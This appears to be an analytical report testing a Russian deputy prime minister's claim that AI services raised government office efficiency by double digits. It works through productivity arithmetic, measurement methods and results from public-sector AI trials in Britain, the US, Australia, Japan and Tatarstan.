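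The Tatarstan slides describe a 600-question benchmark for checking whether language models are "safe". On sensitive historical and cultural topics, an answer scores 0 if it directly contradicts the Russian state's position and 3 if it matches that position almost completely. One sample prompt is a request for an article arguing that the United States made the decisive contribution to defeating Nazi Germany. A model could get full marks on such questions and still be useless for finding a mistake in a draft decree. The official check that the new law requires for both categories may have the same problem, depending on how the government designs it.

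### What office work needs from a model

Even if Russian models are weaker, they could have made the apparatus more efficient. In most of the tasks that Grigorenko and his press service have described, the model works from a text it is given, such as a transcript, a draft or a set of court decisions. It has to pick out what matters and put it in order. That doesn't take advanced reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so a model well behind the best can produce a usable draft.

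The official in the earlier example saves 40 minutes by spending 20 minutes correcting a draft instead of an hour writing up a meeting. If a draft from the best model in the world took only 16 minutes to correct, the saving would be 44 minutes. Almost all of the benefit comes from having a draft at all, so an office that waited for the better model would lose far more than it gained.

This sum leaves out mistakes that the official misses, which may be more common with the ordinary model. Model quality also matters more for some other tasks. Weaker models are less reliable at the reasoning needed to predict which ministry will object to a draft, or to spot a new duty hidden in a changed definition.

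The software around a model can matter as much as the model. If a search fails to find the right court decision, the summary will be bad whichever model writes it. Shadaev expects competition with open models to push Russian developers to improve this software, including the rules a model works by, and so improve particular services.

Smaller models are also much easier to run. Each parameter commonly takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes and one with 235 billion needs about 470. The first fits on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the second needs at least six such chips, before counting the memory for the text it is processing. Developers can compress both, but the larger model would still need about seven times as much memory. If the smaller model writes meeting minutes nearly as well, it is the better choice for an office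 with few chips.

### Chips and data centres

Russia has few AI chips. Sanctions over the war in Ukraine block sales of Nvidia's leading AI chips to Russian companies, and unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe figures cited by bne IntelliNews. Chinese manufacturers serve their own market first. The Russian company Baikal expects to launch its AI chips only around 2029 or 2030.

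Russian AI developers are also short of money and electricity. All of them together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan capital spending of at least $635 billion in 2026, over 250 times as much, although their total includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about the same as one very large American AI campus. Around Moscow, where most of the developers work, utilities are refusing to connect new data centres for lack of capacity.

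These limits affect training much more than everyday use. If 2,000 officials each sent a model 30 requests in an eight-hour day, the total would be 60,000 requests, or about two a second. A few well-equipped servers could handle that even at busy times, so the chip shortage is no reason to doubt that the apparatus could run its 40 services. The shortage is a bigger obstacle to Mishustin's plan for shared AI tools across the state, and to training Russian models that could catch up with the leaders.

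Keeping everything inside Russia also makes the services depend on data centres in a country at war. Sber's data centre in Balakovo, a town on the Volga, came under attack in October 2026. The attack alone doesn't show that GigaChat stopped working. It is even weaker evidence that the apparatus lost any tools, because Grigorenko hasn't named Sber as a supplier or said where the services run. Operators usually protect a service by keeping a second copy ready in another data centre, but that requires more of the chips that Russian companies struggle to buy.

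## What would double-digit efficiency growth mean in working hours?

One improvement in an office can produce four different figures that people call "efficiency". Suppose 15 officials each work 40 hours a week, or 600 hours in total, and together spend 120 of those hours on routine writing such as minutes and summaries. An AI service cuts the 120 hours to 40, and the unit produces the same documents to the same standard. These figures and the other office figures in the calculations below are invented, because Grigorenko gave none.

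| What "efficiency" may mean | Change in this unit |
|---|---|
| Speed on one task | Three times as fast |
| Labour input | 13% fewer hours (520 instead of 600) |
| Productivity | 15% more output per hour |
| Spending | None, if the same 15 people draw the same pay |

Two documents from HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, give official definitions that help to keep these apart. *The Government Efficiency Framework* uses the term "technical efficiency" for cases such as a call centre that still answers 5,000 queries a day with half the staff because software now logs and sorts the calls. The *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* separates savings that release cash from savings that don't but still have a monetary value. The 80 hours saved in the invented unit are the second kind until the office pays for fewer hours.

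The saving must also leave the work as good as before. FRAB's *Efficiency reporting* (2025), a paper for the board that advises on British government accounts, classes savings that reduce output as "non-efficiency" savings. An office that saves hours by no longer checking its minutes may therefore not have become more efficient.

### From hours saved to productivity

If staff save a share *s* of their hours and produce the same output at the same quality, they need only 1 − *s* of the original time. Output per hour therefore grows by:

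productivity growth = 1/(1 − *s*) − 1

Efficiency growth of 10% requires saving about 9.1% of hours, or 3 hours 38 minutes in a 40-hour week. Growth of 50% requires saving a third of hours, and growth of 99% just under half. "Double digits" can therefore mean saving from less than half a day to almost two and a half days per person each week.

It also matters whether the double-digit figure refers to labour input or output per hour. A 60% cut in labour input is a double-digit change, but it makes output per hour two and a half times as high. This could be another reason CNews reported both "double-digit" and "several-fold" gains from the forum, although Grigorenko applied "double digits" to productivity itself in the interview with Vesti.

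The formula assumes that the saved hours are subtracted from the total of paid hours. If the 15 officials are still paid for 600 hours and produce the same documents, output per paid hour hasn't changed. A commercial firm might use the saved time to serve more customers, but the apparatus doesn't control how many draft decrees the ministries send it. Its staff could read each draft more carefully, which may be the best use of the time, but a count of documents wouldn't reflect that.

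*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found a similar gap. It surveyed workers who use generative AI and asked them to estimate their output on particular tasks, with their output before they had the tools set at 100. The time they saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). These self-reported estimates are weak evidence about true output, but they are a good reason not to treat hours saved as extra work done.

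### How a threefold speed-up becomes 15%

Three quantities determine the gain for the whole office. Let *f* be the share of working hours spent on routine tasks that go through AI, and *k* the number of times faster those tasks become. Let *c* be any added checking time, as a share of the original hours. Then:

remaining time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* + *c*

Productivity growth is 1 divided by the remaining time, as a fraction of the original time, minus 1. Without the checking term, this is Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule for how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

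| Routine share *f* | Speed-up *k* | Added checking *c* | Hours left of 600 | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 520 | About 15% |
| 20% | 3 | 5% | 550 | About 9% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 560 | About 7% |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 486 | About 23% |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 300 | 100% |

In the first row, the tool makes a fifth of the work three times as fast, but the rest takes as long as before. A much faster tool wouldn't increase the overall gain much. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, works through the fourth row and notes that even an infinitely fast tool would raise efficiency by only 25%.

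*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work in general and argues that the limit comes from the part of the work that is new each time and needs human thought. In the apparatus, that part probably includes negotiating with ministries and deciding whether a requirement is justified.

Checking time can easily reduce the gain to single digits. In the second row, checking takes 30 hours a week, or two hours per official, and growth falls from 15% to 9%. With these values for *f* and *k*, the unit can spend about 25 extra hours a week on checking before growth drops below 10%. If checking took 80 hours, it would use up the whole saving.

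The calculation must count checking only once. In the earlier example, the official spends 20 minutes correcting a draft of the meeting record instead of an hour writing it, so the threefold speed-up already includes the correction time. The *c* term covers only additional checking, such as a supervisor's second reading or a search through the recording after a ministry complains.

### How both of Grigorenko's phrases can be true

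Much of the time a decision takes is spent waiting, so decisions can be made several times faster even if staff save only a modest share of their working hours.

Suppose a decision on a draft decree takes 12 working days and 40 hours of staff time. A lawyer spends eight of those hours summarising court practice, but the summary takes nine days because other files are ahead in the queue. Approvals take the other three days. With AI, the lawyer needs 2 hours 40 minutes and delivers the summary within a day. The decision now takes four days, so it is three times as fast. Staff time falls from 40 hours to 34 hours 40 minutes, so productivity rises by 15%.

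The speed-up depends on where the delay was. If the summary was always ready before a fixed weekly meeting, producing it faster would not bring the decision forward. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes this point about its own formula, noting that real work isn't a single sequence of steps and that a faster draft saves no days if it then waits for a compulsory review.

AI can slow decisions down even while it raises productivity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show how. The average wait depends on how busy the staff are, how long tasks take on average, and how much task times vary. Variation matters because a few very long tasks hold up everything behind them.

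Their formula gives the average wait in an invented office that receives four drafts every five hours on average, at random times, and handles them one by one. By hand, each draft takes exactly one hour, and the average wait before work starts is two hours. With AI, a draft takes half an hour, but one in 20 contains a mistake that later takes another eight hours to fix. Average staff time per draft falls from 60 minutes to 54, so productivity grows by 11%, but the average wait rises from two hours to five and a half.

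So both phrases can be true of the same office if the tools shorten the stages that were holding decisions up, serious mistakes are rare, and routine tasks fill enough of the week. If the tools make routine tasks three times as fast and add no checking, those tasks must take up at least 14% of all hours for productivity to grow by 10%. If checking adds 5% to total hours, the minimum rises to 21%.

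This is why Grigorenko's condition, "if all routine operations", matters. If routine work fills 20% of the week but only half of it goes through AI, *f* is 10% and growth is 7%, which is below double digits.

The phrases also fit a very wide range of offices. At a threefold speed-up, any routine share from 14% to nearly 75% gives double-digit growth, so the claim is easy to believe but not very informative.

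### Counting what a government office produces

Productivity also requires a measure of output, which is difficult to find for a government office. Its work, such as checking draft decrees, isn't sold, so it can't be valued at the prices customers pay, as a bakery's output can. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) describes two ways to measure output without prices.

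The simpler method values output at what it cost to produce. Statisticians call this "inputs equals outputs", and it makes productivity constant by definition. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses it for about a third of public service output, including a category that covers "executive and legislative organs", where the apparatus would probably belong. If a similar British office did the same work with a tenth fewer inputs, the official method would show output falling by a tenth and productivity unchanged.

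The better method counts activities and adjusts them for quality. ONS weights each activity by its cost. Suppose an office reviews 100 bills a year at 20 hours each and writes 1,000 briefing notes at one hour each. With AI, staff then write 2,000 notes a year. A plain count of documents rises by 91%, while a count weighted by the original hours rises by 33%. If nobody needed the extra notes, the true gain in output is zero.

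Such a jump is a real possibility in the apparatus, where Grigorenko says staff can now get a briefing note by pressing a button.

The Statistics Authority explains the need for quality adjustment with the example of a factory that makes one good brick in one period and two broken bricks in the next. The number of bricks doubles, but output adjusted for quality falls to zero. For benefit payments, ONS adjusts output by the share of spending that is free of fraud and error. The apparatus could similarly adjust its output of meeting minutes by the share that need no correction after approval. Briefing notes are harder to judge, because their value depends on whether they helped someone decide well, and a bad decision may have had other causes.

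Measuring a few kinds of document well would therefore be more practical for the apparatus than seeking one figure for everything it does.

### How to measure the gain

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, describes a hypothetical trial that the apparatus could copy almost unchanged. A department randomly divides the civil servants who write briefing notes for ministers into a group with an AI tool and a group without it. Both groups record how many notes they write and how long the notes take. An independent expert scores a random sample of the notes without knowing which were written with the tool.

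In the guidance's invented results, both groups write about five briefing notes each. A note takes 3 hours 15 minutes with the tool and 4 hours 55 minutes without it, and the quality scores are 80% and 81%. The tool therefore cuts the time per note by 34%, which raises productivity on briefing notes by 51%. If briefing notes take up a fifth of the working week and nothing else changes, the gain for the whole office is about 7%. A minister could accurately report the gain on briefing notes and leave the audience thinking it applied to everyone's work.

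The invented department surveys its staff beforehand about their backgrounds, the notes they write and their views of AI, but it logs hours only during the test. The guidance also recommends a baseline, which for the apparatus would be a record of hours, output and quality from before staff had the tool. Without a baseline, people compare the new process with their memory of the old one, and they may remember the worst cases best.

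A baseline alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, and the apparatus has had at least one other big change. On 11 June 2026 the Russian government said on its website that a project to streamline paperwork, also led by Grigorenko, had sped up document handling in the apparatus. The project counts redundant documents, paper documents, manual data entry and unnecessary approvals. Grigorenko had already said that it sped up decisions across the state apparatus, and he later said much the same of AI. The government used the apparatus's experience to extend the project to other federal bodies in 2026, so some of the apparatus's own streamlining may predate the AI pilot. But if the two overlapped, a comparison of 2025 with 2026 would combine their effects. For example, if streamlining cut hours by 8% and AI then cut the remaining hours by 5%, productivity would grow by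 14%, although AI alone would have raised it by only 5%.

Random assignment solves this problem because both groups work under the new paperwork rules and only one has the AI. It also stops managers from giving the tool to their best or keenest staff and crediting it with their results. According to the guidance, digital tools suit this method because an office can easily control who has access. A small office can randomly choose who uses the tool each day, though switching back and forth may confuse people.

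The next best method relies on staggered access, since some units of the apparatus probably had tools during the pilot that others lacked. If the apparatus kept records of working time, analysts could compare how much each group's hours changed over the same months. This works only if both groups' hours would have changed by the same amount without the tools, which is doubtful if the pilot units volunteered.

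The choice of tasks can distort the result as much as the choice of people. Among 40 services, a few will almost certainly look excellent, partly by luck, and managers will mention those. A random sample of all documents, including those where staff tried AI and gave up, avoids this bias.

Selection can also make a gain look smaller than it is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested software developers with and without AI. Developers returning from an earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR warned that the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

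Staff may work unusually hard with a new tool while the deputy prime minister takes a personal interest in it, or work slowly while they learn to use it. The trial should therefore last for months, and the office should repeat it when developers change the model.

Officials should log their time as they work instead of estimating it afterwards. METR found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up could be quite unreliable. An electronic document system already records when a file arrives and leaves, but not how long anyone worked on it, which may be only ten minutes for a file that stays open all afternoon.

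Analysts then have to add up the hours correctly. Suppose AI lengthens a short task from 10 minutes to 15 but cuts a long one from 100 minutes to 70. The average of the two percentage changes is a 10% increase, but total time falls by 23%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends using total time because managers want to know how many hours they saved.

Without blind grading, the fastest worker may be the one who checks least. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI on a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better on time alone, but that brief still has both mistakes. Graders shouldn't know which documents came from AI, because they may then judge them too harshly or too kindly.

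In Lijo's experiment, AI systems checked drafts that other AI had written. When Lijo told a checker that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the checker had the true rate. People may behave differently, but officials whose managers keep praising a tool could easily start trusting it too much.

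The office also needs to count corrections made after approval in every ministry that received the document. Lijo offers a simple way to weigh them against the time saved. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra mistakes in every 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes per 100 tasks and is worth using only if each mistake takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to correct. A misspelt name in the meeting minutes takes far less time than that, but a wrongly recorded agreement on a subsidy might take more once officials in three ministries have exchanged letters about it.

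The count should include busy weeks. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when work piles up, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer AI drafts, because each check delays everything else in the queue. A trial in a quiet month could miss the mistakes this causes.

The apparatus could still run a useful trial, although its 40 services are already in place. It could offer extra training to randomly chosen staff and see whether their hours and error rates change, a method the guidance also recommends. It could also log hours in every unit for a few months, then introduce the planned "proactive" services in randomly chosen units first.

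## What have trials in other government offices found?

Governments in several countries have tested AI assistants on their own staff, and most report average time savings of roughly 20 minutes to an hour a day. A tool has to save about 44 minutes of an eight-hour day to raise productivity by 10%, so some of these results reach double digits and others fall well short.

Nearly all the figures are workers' own estimates of the time they saved. Most also date from 2024 or early 2025, when models were much weaker than those available in October 2026. A randomised trial of a 2026 model would be a better guide to how AI affects the apparatus's efficiency, but no government seems to have published one.

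### The British Copilot trials

In the largest trial, 12 British government organisations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches an office's own files, so it overlaps with several of the apparatus's services. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is 5.4% of an eight-hour day, or a 5.7% rise in productivity.

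The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counting the top one as 60 minutes. This understates the savings of anyone who saved more than an hour. But nearly two thirds of the participants didn't answer, and people who have stopped using a tool are less likely to fill in a survey about it. If those who didn't answer saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be nine minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed the work.

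The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, did use a comparison group. It gave Copilot to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. All of them worked in central offices, whose work is closer to the apparatus's than a jobcentre's is. The department's *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users. Both groups estimated how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, and analysts adjusted for differences in grade, age, job and interest in AI. They concluded that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

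It's unclear whether 19 minutes is the saving for a whole day. It is the average of eight separate savings, which range from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. Together, the eight come to 155 minutes a day, which isn't believable because only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

The estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for interest in AI, without which the saving was only 10 to 12 minutes. The Department for Work and Pensions argues that people who are keen on AI would have spent longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. But it asked users about their original interest after they had been using Copilot for months, and those who liked it may have remembered being keener than they were. If the figure does describe a whole day, a saving of 10 to 19 minutes would be productivity growth of 2% to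 4%.

### Did the Department for Business and Trade find no gain?

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time Copilot saved led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. But testing for a productivity gain was not a key aim, and the department collected little data on it, so a real gain could have gone undetected.

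The department's diaries are more informative. The department had 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024 and gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. For one week, 300 users kept diaries of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool.

The evaluators then counted time as a loss if someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on drafting a document only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but cut the saving on data analysis from two hours to 36 minutes. Generating images and scheduling meetings showed a net loss of time.

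This correction determines whether the gain reaches double digits. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks in the diaries gives about 4.6 hours per person per week before the correction and two hours after it. In a 40-hour week, those savings mean productivity growth of 13% and 5%. (The higher figure leaves out proofreading, for which the department published no uncorrected average.)

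The correction may be too harsh. Someone who uses Copilot to write minutes for a meeting that would otherwise have had none has created extra work, but the minutes may be useful. Still, the time it would have taken to write them by hand doesn't count as time saved, because nobody would have spent it. The apparatus's push-button briefing notes raise the same problem.

Two hours a week is 24 minutes per working day, very close to the cross-government figure of 26. But the department also took part in the cross-government trial, so some of the same people may have supplied both estimates, which makes the match weaker confirmation than if the trials had been separate.

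### Pennsylvania, Australia and Japan

The highest figure comes from the American state of Pennsylvania, where about 175 employees used ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of OpenAI's chatbot, in a year-long pilot. They came from 14 state agencies and included lawyers and construction project managers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In exit surveys, they reported saving 95 minutes a day, according to Government Technology, a magazine for public sector IT staff. Over a full working week, that would raise productivity by 25%.

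The participants were volunteers, and 136 of them gave feedback. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that they don't represent the state's workforce. The saving of 95 minutes a day may also not be an average across all workdays. The Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration's Generative AI Pilot for State Workers* describes it as the time saved "while using ChatGPT", which could mean only the days when people used it. Someone who used it two days out of five would then save an average of 38 minutes a day, and their productivity would grow by just under 9%.

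The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer ran a smaller pilot. Its report, *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), gives average savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day, again based on surveys.

Australia's government distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated the trial, acknowledges that agencies nominated the staff who received them. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) links the trial's time saving to particular kinds of work, such as taking notes and writing minutes, so the hour may apply only to people who do a lot of that work. If everyone saved an hour every day, productivity would grow by 14%.

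Australia's Treasury ran its own 14-week trial with 218 staff in the middle of 2024. They used Copilot less than expected, although it helped with basic tasks. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the evaluators calculated that the tool would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level official about 13 minutes a week, which is about half of one percent of a 40-hour week. An office can therefore have good reason to keep an AI tool that raises efficiency by far less than double digits. The apparatus's decision in June to extend its services to every unit is consistent with either a small or a large gain.

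The newest figure comes from Japan's Digital Agency, which in October 2026 published its first survey of people who use Gennai, an AI system for government employees. AiSeek's *71.7%&nbsp;of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, gives the estimated saving as about 1.83 hours per user per week, or 22 minutes a day. Just over half of respondents felt they saved at least an hour a week, while 31.2% rarely or never used the system.

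### Tatarstan's GosPrompt

The closest Russian comparison is GosPrompt, Tatarstan's tool for officials. According to the Tatarstan slides, 1,544 civil servants use it daily, saving at least 8% of their time each month on average, and it improves the quality of the work in about 20% of tasks. Saving 8% of working time would raise productivity by 8.7%, just short of double digits, but the gain could be larger because 8% is a minimum.

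The slides don't explain how the 8% was measured, and they mention no survey, timings or comparison group. They do outline a way of testing AI models, which starts by analysing officials' real chat histories and sorting the tasks into groups. Chat histories can show what officials use the tool for, but not how long the same tasks would have taken by hand.

It is also unclear what the 8% is a share of. If it means all working time, each official saves 3 hours 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. Officials average four tasks a week, apparently with GosPrompt, according to the slides, so each task would have to save 48 minutes, which is plausible for a long report but not for a short letter. If the 8% covers only the time spent on those four tasks, and each takes an hour by hand, the saving is less than 20 minutes a week, or under 1% of working time.

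At the time of its 8% estimate, Tatarstan's government had a much higher target for 2026. It wanted every civil servant to do 60% of their tasks 40% faster and better. If all tasks take equally long and "40% faster" means 40% less time, total hours would fall by 24% and productivity would grow by 32%.

### Which savings reach 10%?

The table converts each saving into productivity growth with the formula given earlier, assuming an eight-hour day, a 40-hour week and a saving on every working day.

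| Trial | How measured | Reported saving | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cross-government trial, Copilot, 2024 | Survey of 7,115 users, no comparison group | 26 minutes a day | 6% |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot, 2024–25 | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, not randomised | 10–19 minutes a day | 2–4% |
| UK Department for Business and Trade, Copilot, 2024 | 300 diaries, corrected for unused and extra work | 2 hours a week | 5% |
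| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT, results published 2025 | Exit surveys of volunteers | 95 minutes a day | 25% |
| North Carolina treasurer, ChatGPT, 2025 | Surveys before and after | 30–60 minutes a day or more | 7–14% or more |
| Australian government, Copilot, 2024 | Survey of nominated staff | 60 minutes a day | 14% |
| Japan, Gennai, 2026 | Survey | 1.83 hours a week | 5% |
| Tatarstan, GosPrompt, undated | Not stated | At least 8% of time | At least 9% |

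British civil servants typically work 37 hours a week, which makes their percentages slightly higher but doesn't lift any of them to 10%.

All the results above 10% come from surveys, and those from Pennsylvania and Australia may not reflect an ordinary employee's typical day. The two British evaluations that did the most to correct for bias had results of 5% or less. One used a comparison group, and the other made a deduction for wasted work.

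One British trial of a different kind of tool did reach double digits. More than 1,000 programmers and engineers in 50 departments used AI coding assistants and said they saved almost an hour a day, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The exact figure, 56 minutes, means productivity growth of 13%. The trial's report warned that answers about different tasks might overlap and that respondents might be too optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Programming also suits AI better than much office work, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

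In practice people fill the hours they save, but the conversion treats those hours as ones the office no longer needs. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time used it for other work tasks, and around 60% used some of it to improve their work or plan. A few employees at the Department for Business and Trade used the time to attend training or take a lunchtime walk.

### How reliable are workers' own estimates?

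Estimates of the time AI saves in scheduling meetings vary widely, even among British civil servants who used the same program at about the same time. In the cross-government survey they saved nine minutes, and in the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis 19 minutes a day. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, each use added 36 minutes after the correction, though only 14 diary entries concerned scheduling. A minister could cite whichever figure was most convenient, although the three don't strictly contradict one another because the questions differed.

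General questions about productivity are even less useful. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Around 80% of those who used generative AI said it had a positive effect on their productivity. The share was very similar in the researchers' 2023 survey of British staff, although AI models improved greatly between the two surveys. Someone who saves two minutes and someone who saves two hours can both answer yes, so the answers can't show whether the gains have grown.

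The respondents came from an online platform that pays people to take surveys, and they may be keener on technology than their colleagues. Esnaashari and colleagues also found that only 29% of users thought AI had raised what their employers expected of them. A large rise in output would probably have led more managers to raise their expectations, though managers can be slow to notice such a change.

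### Tests that measured the work

The strongest evidence from a public institution is a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, planned for April to July 2024 according to its registry entry. The bank tested 143 employees, about 7% of its staff, on two tasks typical of its work: understanding complex documents and analysing data. According to *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff with AI finished the document task 34% faster than the control group, and their answers scored 17% higher for quality. Results were mixed across the tasks, and the researchers concluded that the benefit depends on the task.

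If "34% faster" means 34% less time, the gain is 51% on the task but only about 7% for an office where such tasks fill a fifth of the week, which happens to match the invented briefing-note trial described earlier. For the office to gain 10%, such tasks would have to fill about 27% of the week, or nearly 11 hours. That is plausible for the apparatus, whose staff read draft decrees and other documents for a living. The Irish result supports Grigorenko's claim more than any other here, provided that the apparatus's tools work as well on real files as the bank's did in a test.

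The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. People with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. The difference in average time for emails was 13 seconds.

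Copilot users were less accurate on the other two tasks. They spent 25 minutes on an Excel data analysis that the others finished in under 21, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy against the others' 2.7. They made presentations almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. The groups were so small that one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these results. Still, the Excel result is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because the department's diarists believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

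Larger experiments are possible where computers already log every task. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff with access to an AI assistant took 8.2% less time to identify a customer's problem, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, or less than six seconds. Customers were slightly more satisfied, but the share who came back within three days hardly changed, so the assistant probably didn't help staff solve more problems.

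The result is weak evidence of how much time AI saves on a legal summary, because customer service staff answer short questions while a customer waits. But it shows that the measured gain can be small even in an office where AI clearly works.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours. The workers may still have saved that time, since finishing a task faster needn't change anyone's pay or hours. But even their own average estimate was well below a double-digit gain.

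### Errors and checking time

Few of the trials measured mistakes. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, 43% said they hadn't, and 11% weren't sure. Most of the others didn't answer. The 22% is the share of respondents who noticed a mistake, not how often Copilot made one. Someone who found one mistake in 100 documents counts the same as someone who found 50, and someone who missed every mistake isn't included.

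People who asked Copilot only to improve the tone or grammar of an email they had already written did not encounter false information. The apparatus's services for searching data and summarising court decisions carry more risk of false information, because they supply facts the official didn't already have.

In about half of the diary entries on writing emails and summarising meetings, users spent less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot. They spent more time on checks in about 30% of the entries on presentations and computer code. Less checking could mean that the drafts were cleaner or that people trusted them too readily, and the diaries don't show which.

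Government Technology reported that staff in Pennsylvania, too, often had to correct errors and bias in ChatGPT's output. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to check whether the AI output was relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the task by hand from the start.

Staff whose work most resembles the apparatus's were among those who benefited less. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot useful for simple jobs but not particularly for their roles. One explained that in legal text "it's important that every word is right". The Government Digital Service found that policy teams struggled when a subject was nuanced or sources disagreed, as happens with a draft decree on which three ministries have different opinions.

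### Would newer models save more?

Newer models would probably do better on some tasks. The British trials ended by March 2025, and an assistant that failed at Excel and presentations then may well manage them now. Even if Russian models trail the leading ones by six to eight months, as Profile's tag on Shadaev's remarks suggests, an up-to-date Russian model in October 2026 should be better than anything the British civil servants used. The apparatus also has tools for specific jobs, such as checking drafts for excessive requirements, whereas British staff had to find their own uses for Copilot, a general assistant. A gain larger than the British one is therefore plausible.

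Better models don't automatically save an office much more time, however, because staff still have to negotiate and attend meetings. The Japanese survey, the only one here from late 2026, found savings of 22 minutes a day, slightly below the British average two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and tools, and many of the Japanese respondents hardly used theirs. But if newer models had transformed ordinary office work, the Japanese figure should have been higher.

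Evaluations also appear too slowly to settle the matter. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its own AI tool, came out on 28 September 2026, a week before Grigorenko's speech. The trial had ended in March 2025, and by the time the evaluation was published, the government had replaced the department with a new one.

Repeating an old experiment with a new model would be quicker. The Australian design in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* would suit this well. Each public servant gets four fictional tasks based on policy work, has up to 30 minutes for each, and uses AI on two of them chosen at random. Public servants outside the experiment grade the answers. Researchers could give the same tasks to similar staff with a 2024 model and a 2026 model, then compare the results to see how much of the gain comes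 from better AI.

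## Who checks the claim, and would it show in staffing or budgets?

Grigorenko reported the gain, runs the office that made it and leads the main bodies that set and monitor Russia's AI targets. The state's regular checks on AI mostly cover ministries and agencies, which supply much of the data themselves. Even a large gain might not show up in the apparatus's payroll, because staff can spend the hours they save on other work.

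### Who sets the targets

Russia runs its AI policy on three levels, according to the law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). A presidential commission at the top coordinates and monitors the development of AI and its use in the economy, social services and public administration. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, co-chair it, Российская газета reported. Grigorenko alone heads the government subcommittee below it, whose membership Mishustin approved on 6 March 2026. Regional leaders are setting up their own task forces.

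The subcommittee picks priority areas for AI, develops criteria for Russian models, and plans data centres and state support for the industry. Its members include Shadaev, seven other ministers, and officials from the finance ministry and the Federal Security Service. The ministers' draft decrees must pass through Grigorenko's apparatus to reach the cabinet, so they have little to gain from questioning his figures. Oreshkin is better placed to question them because he works for the president, but he would still need the apparatus's own records.

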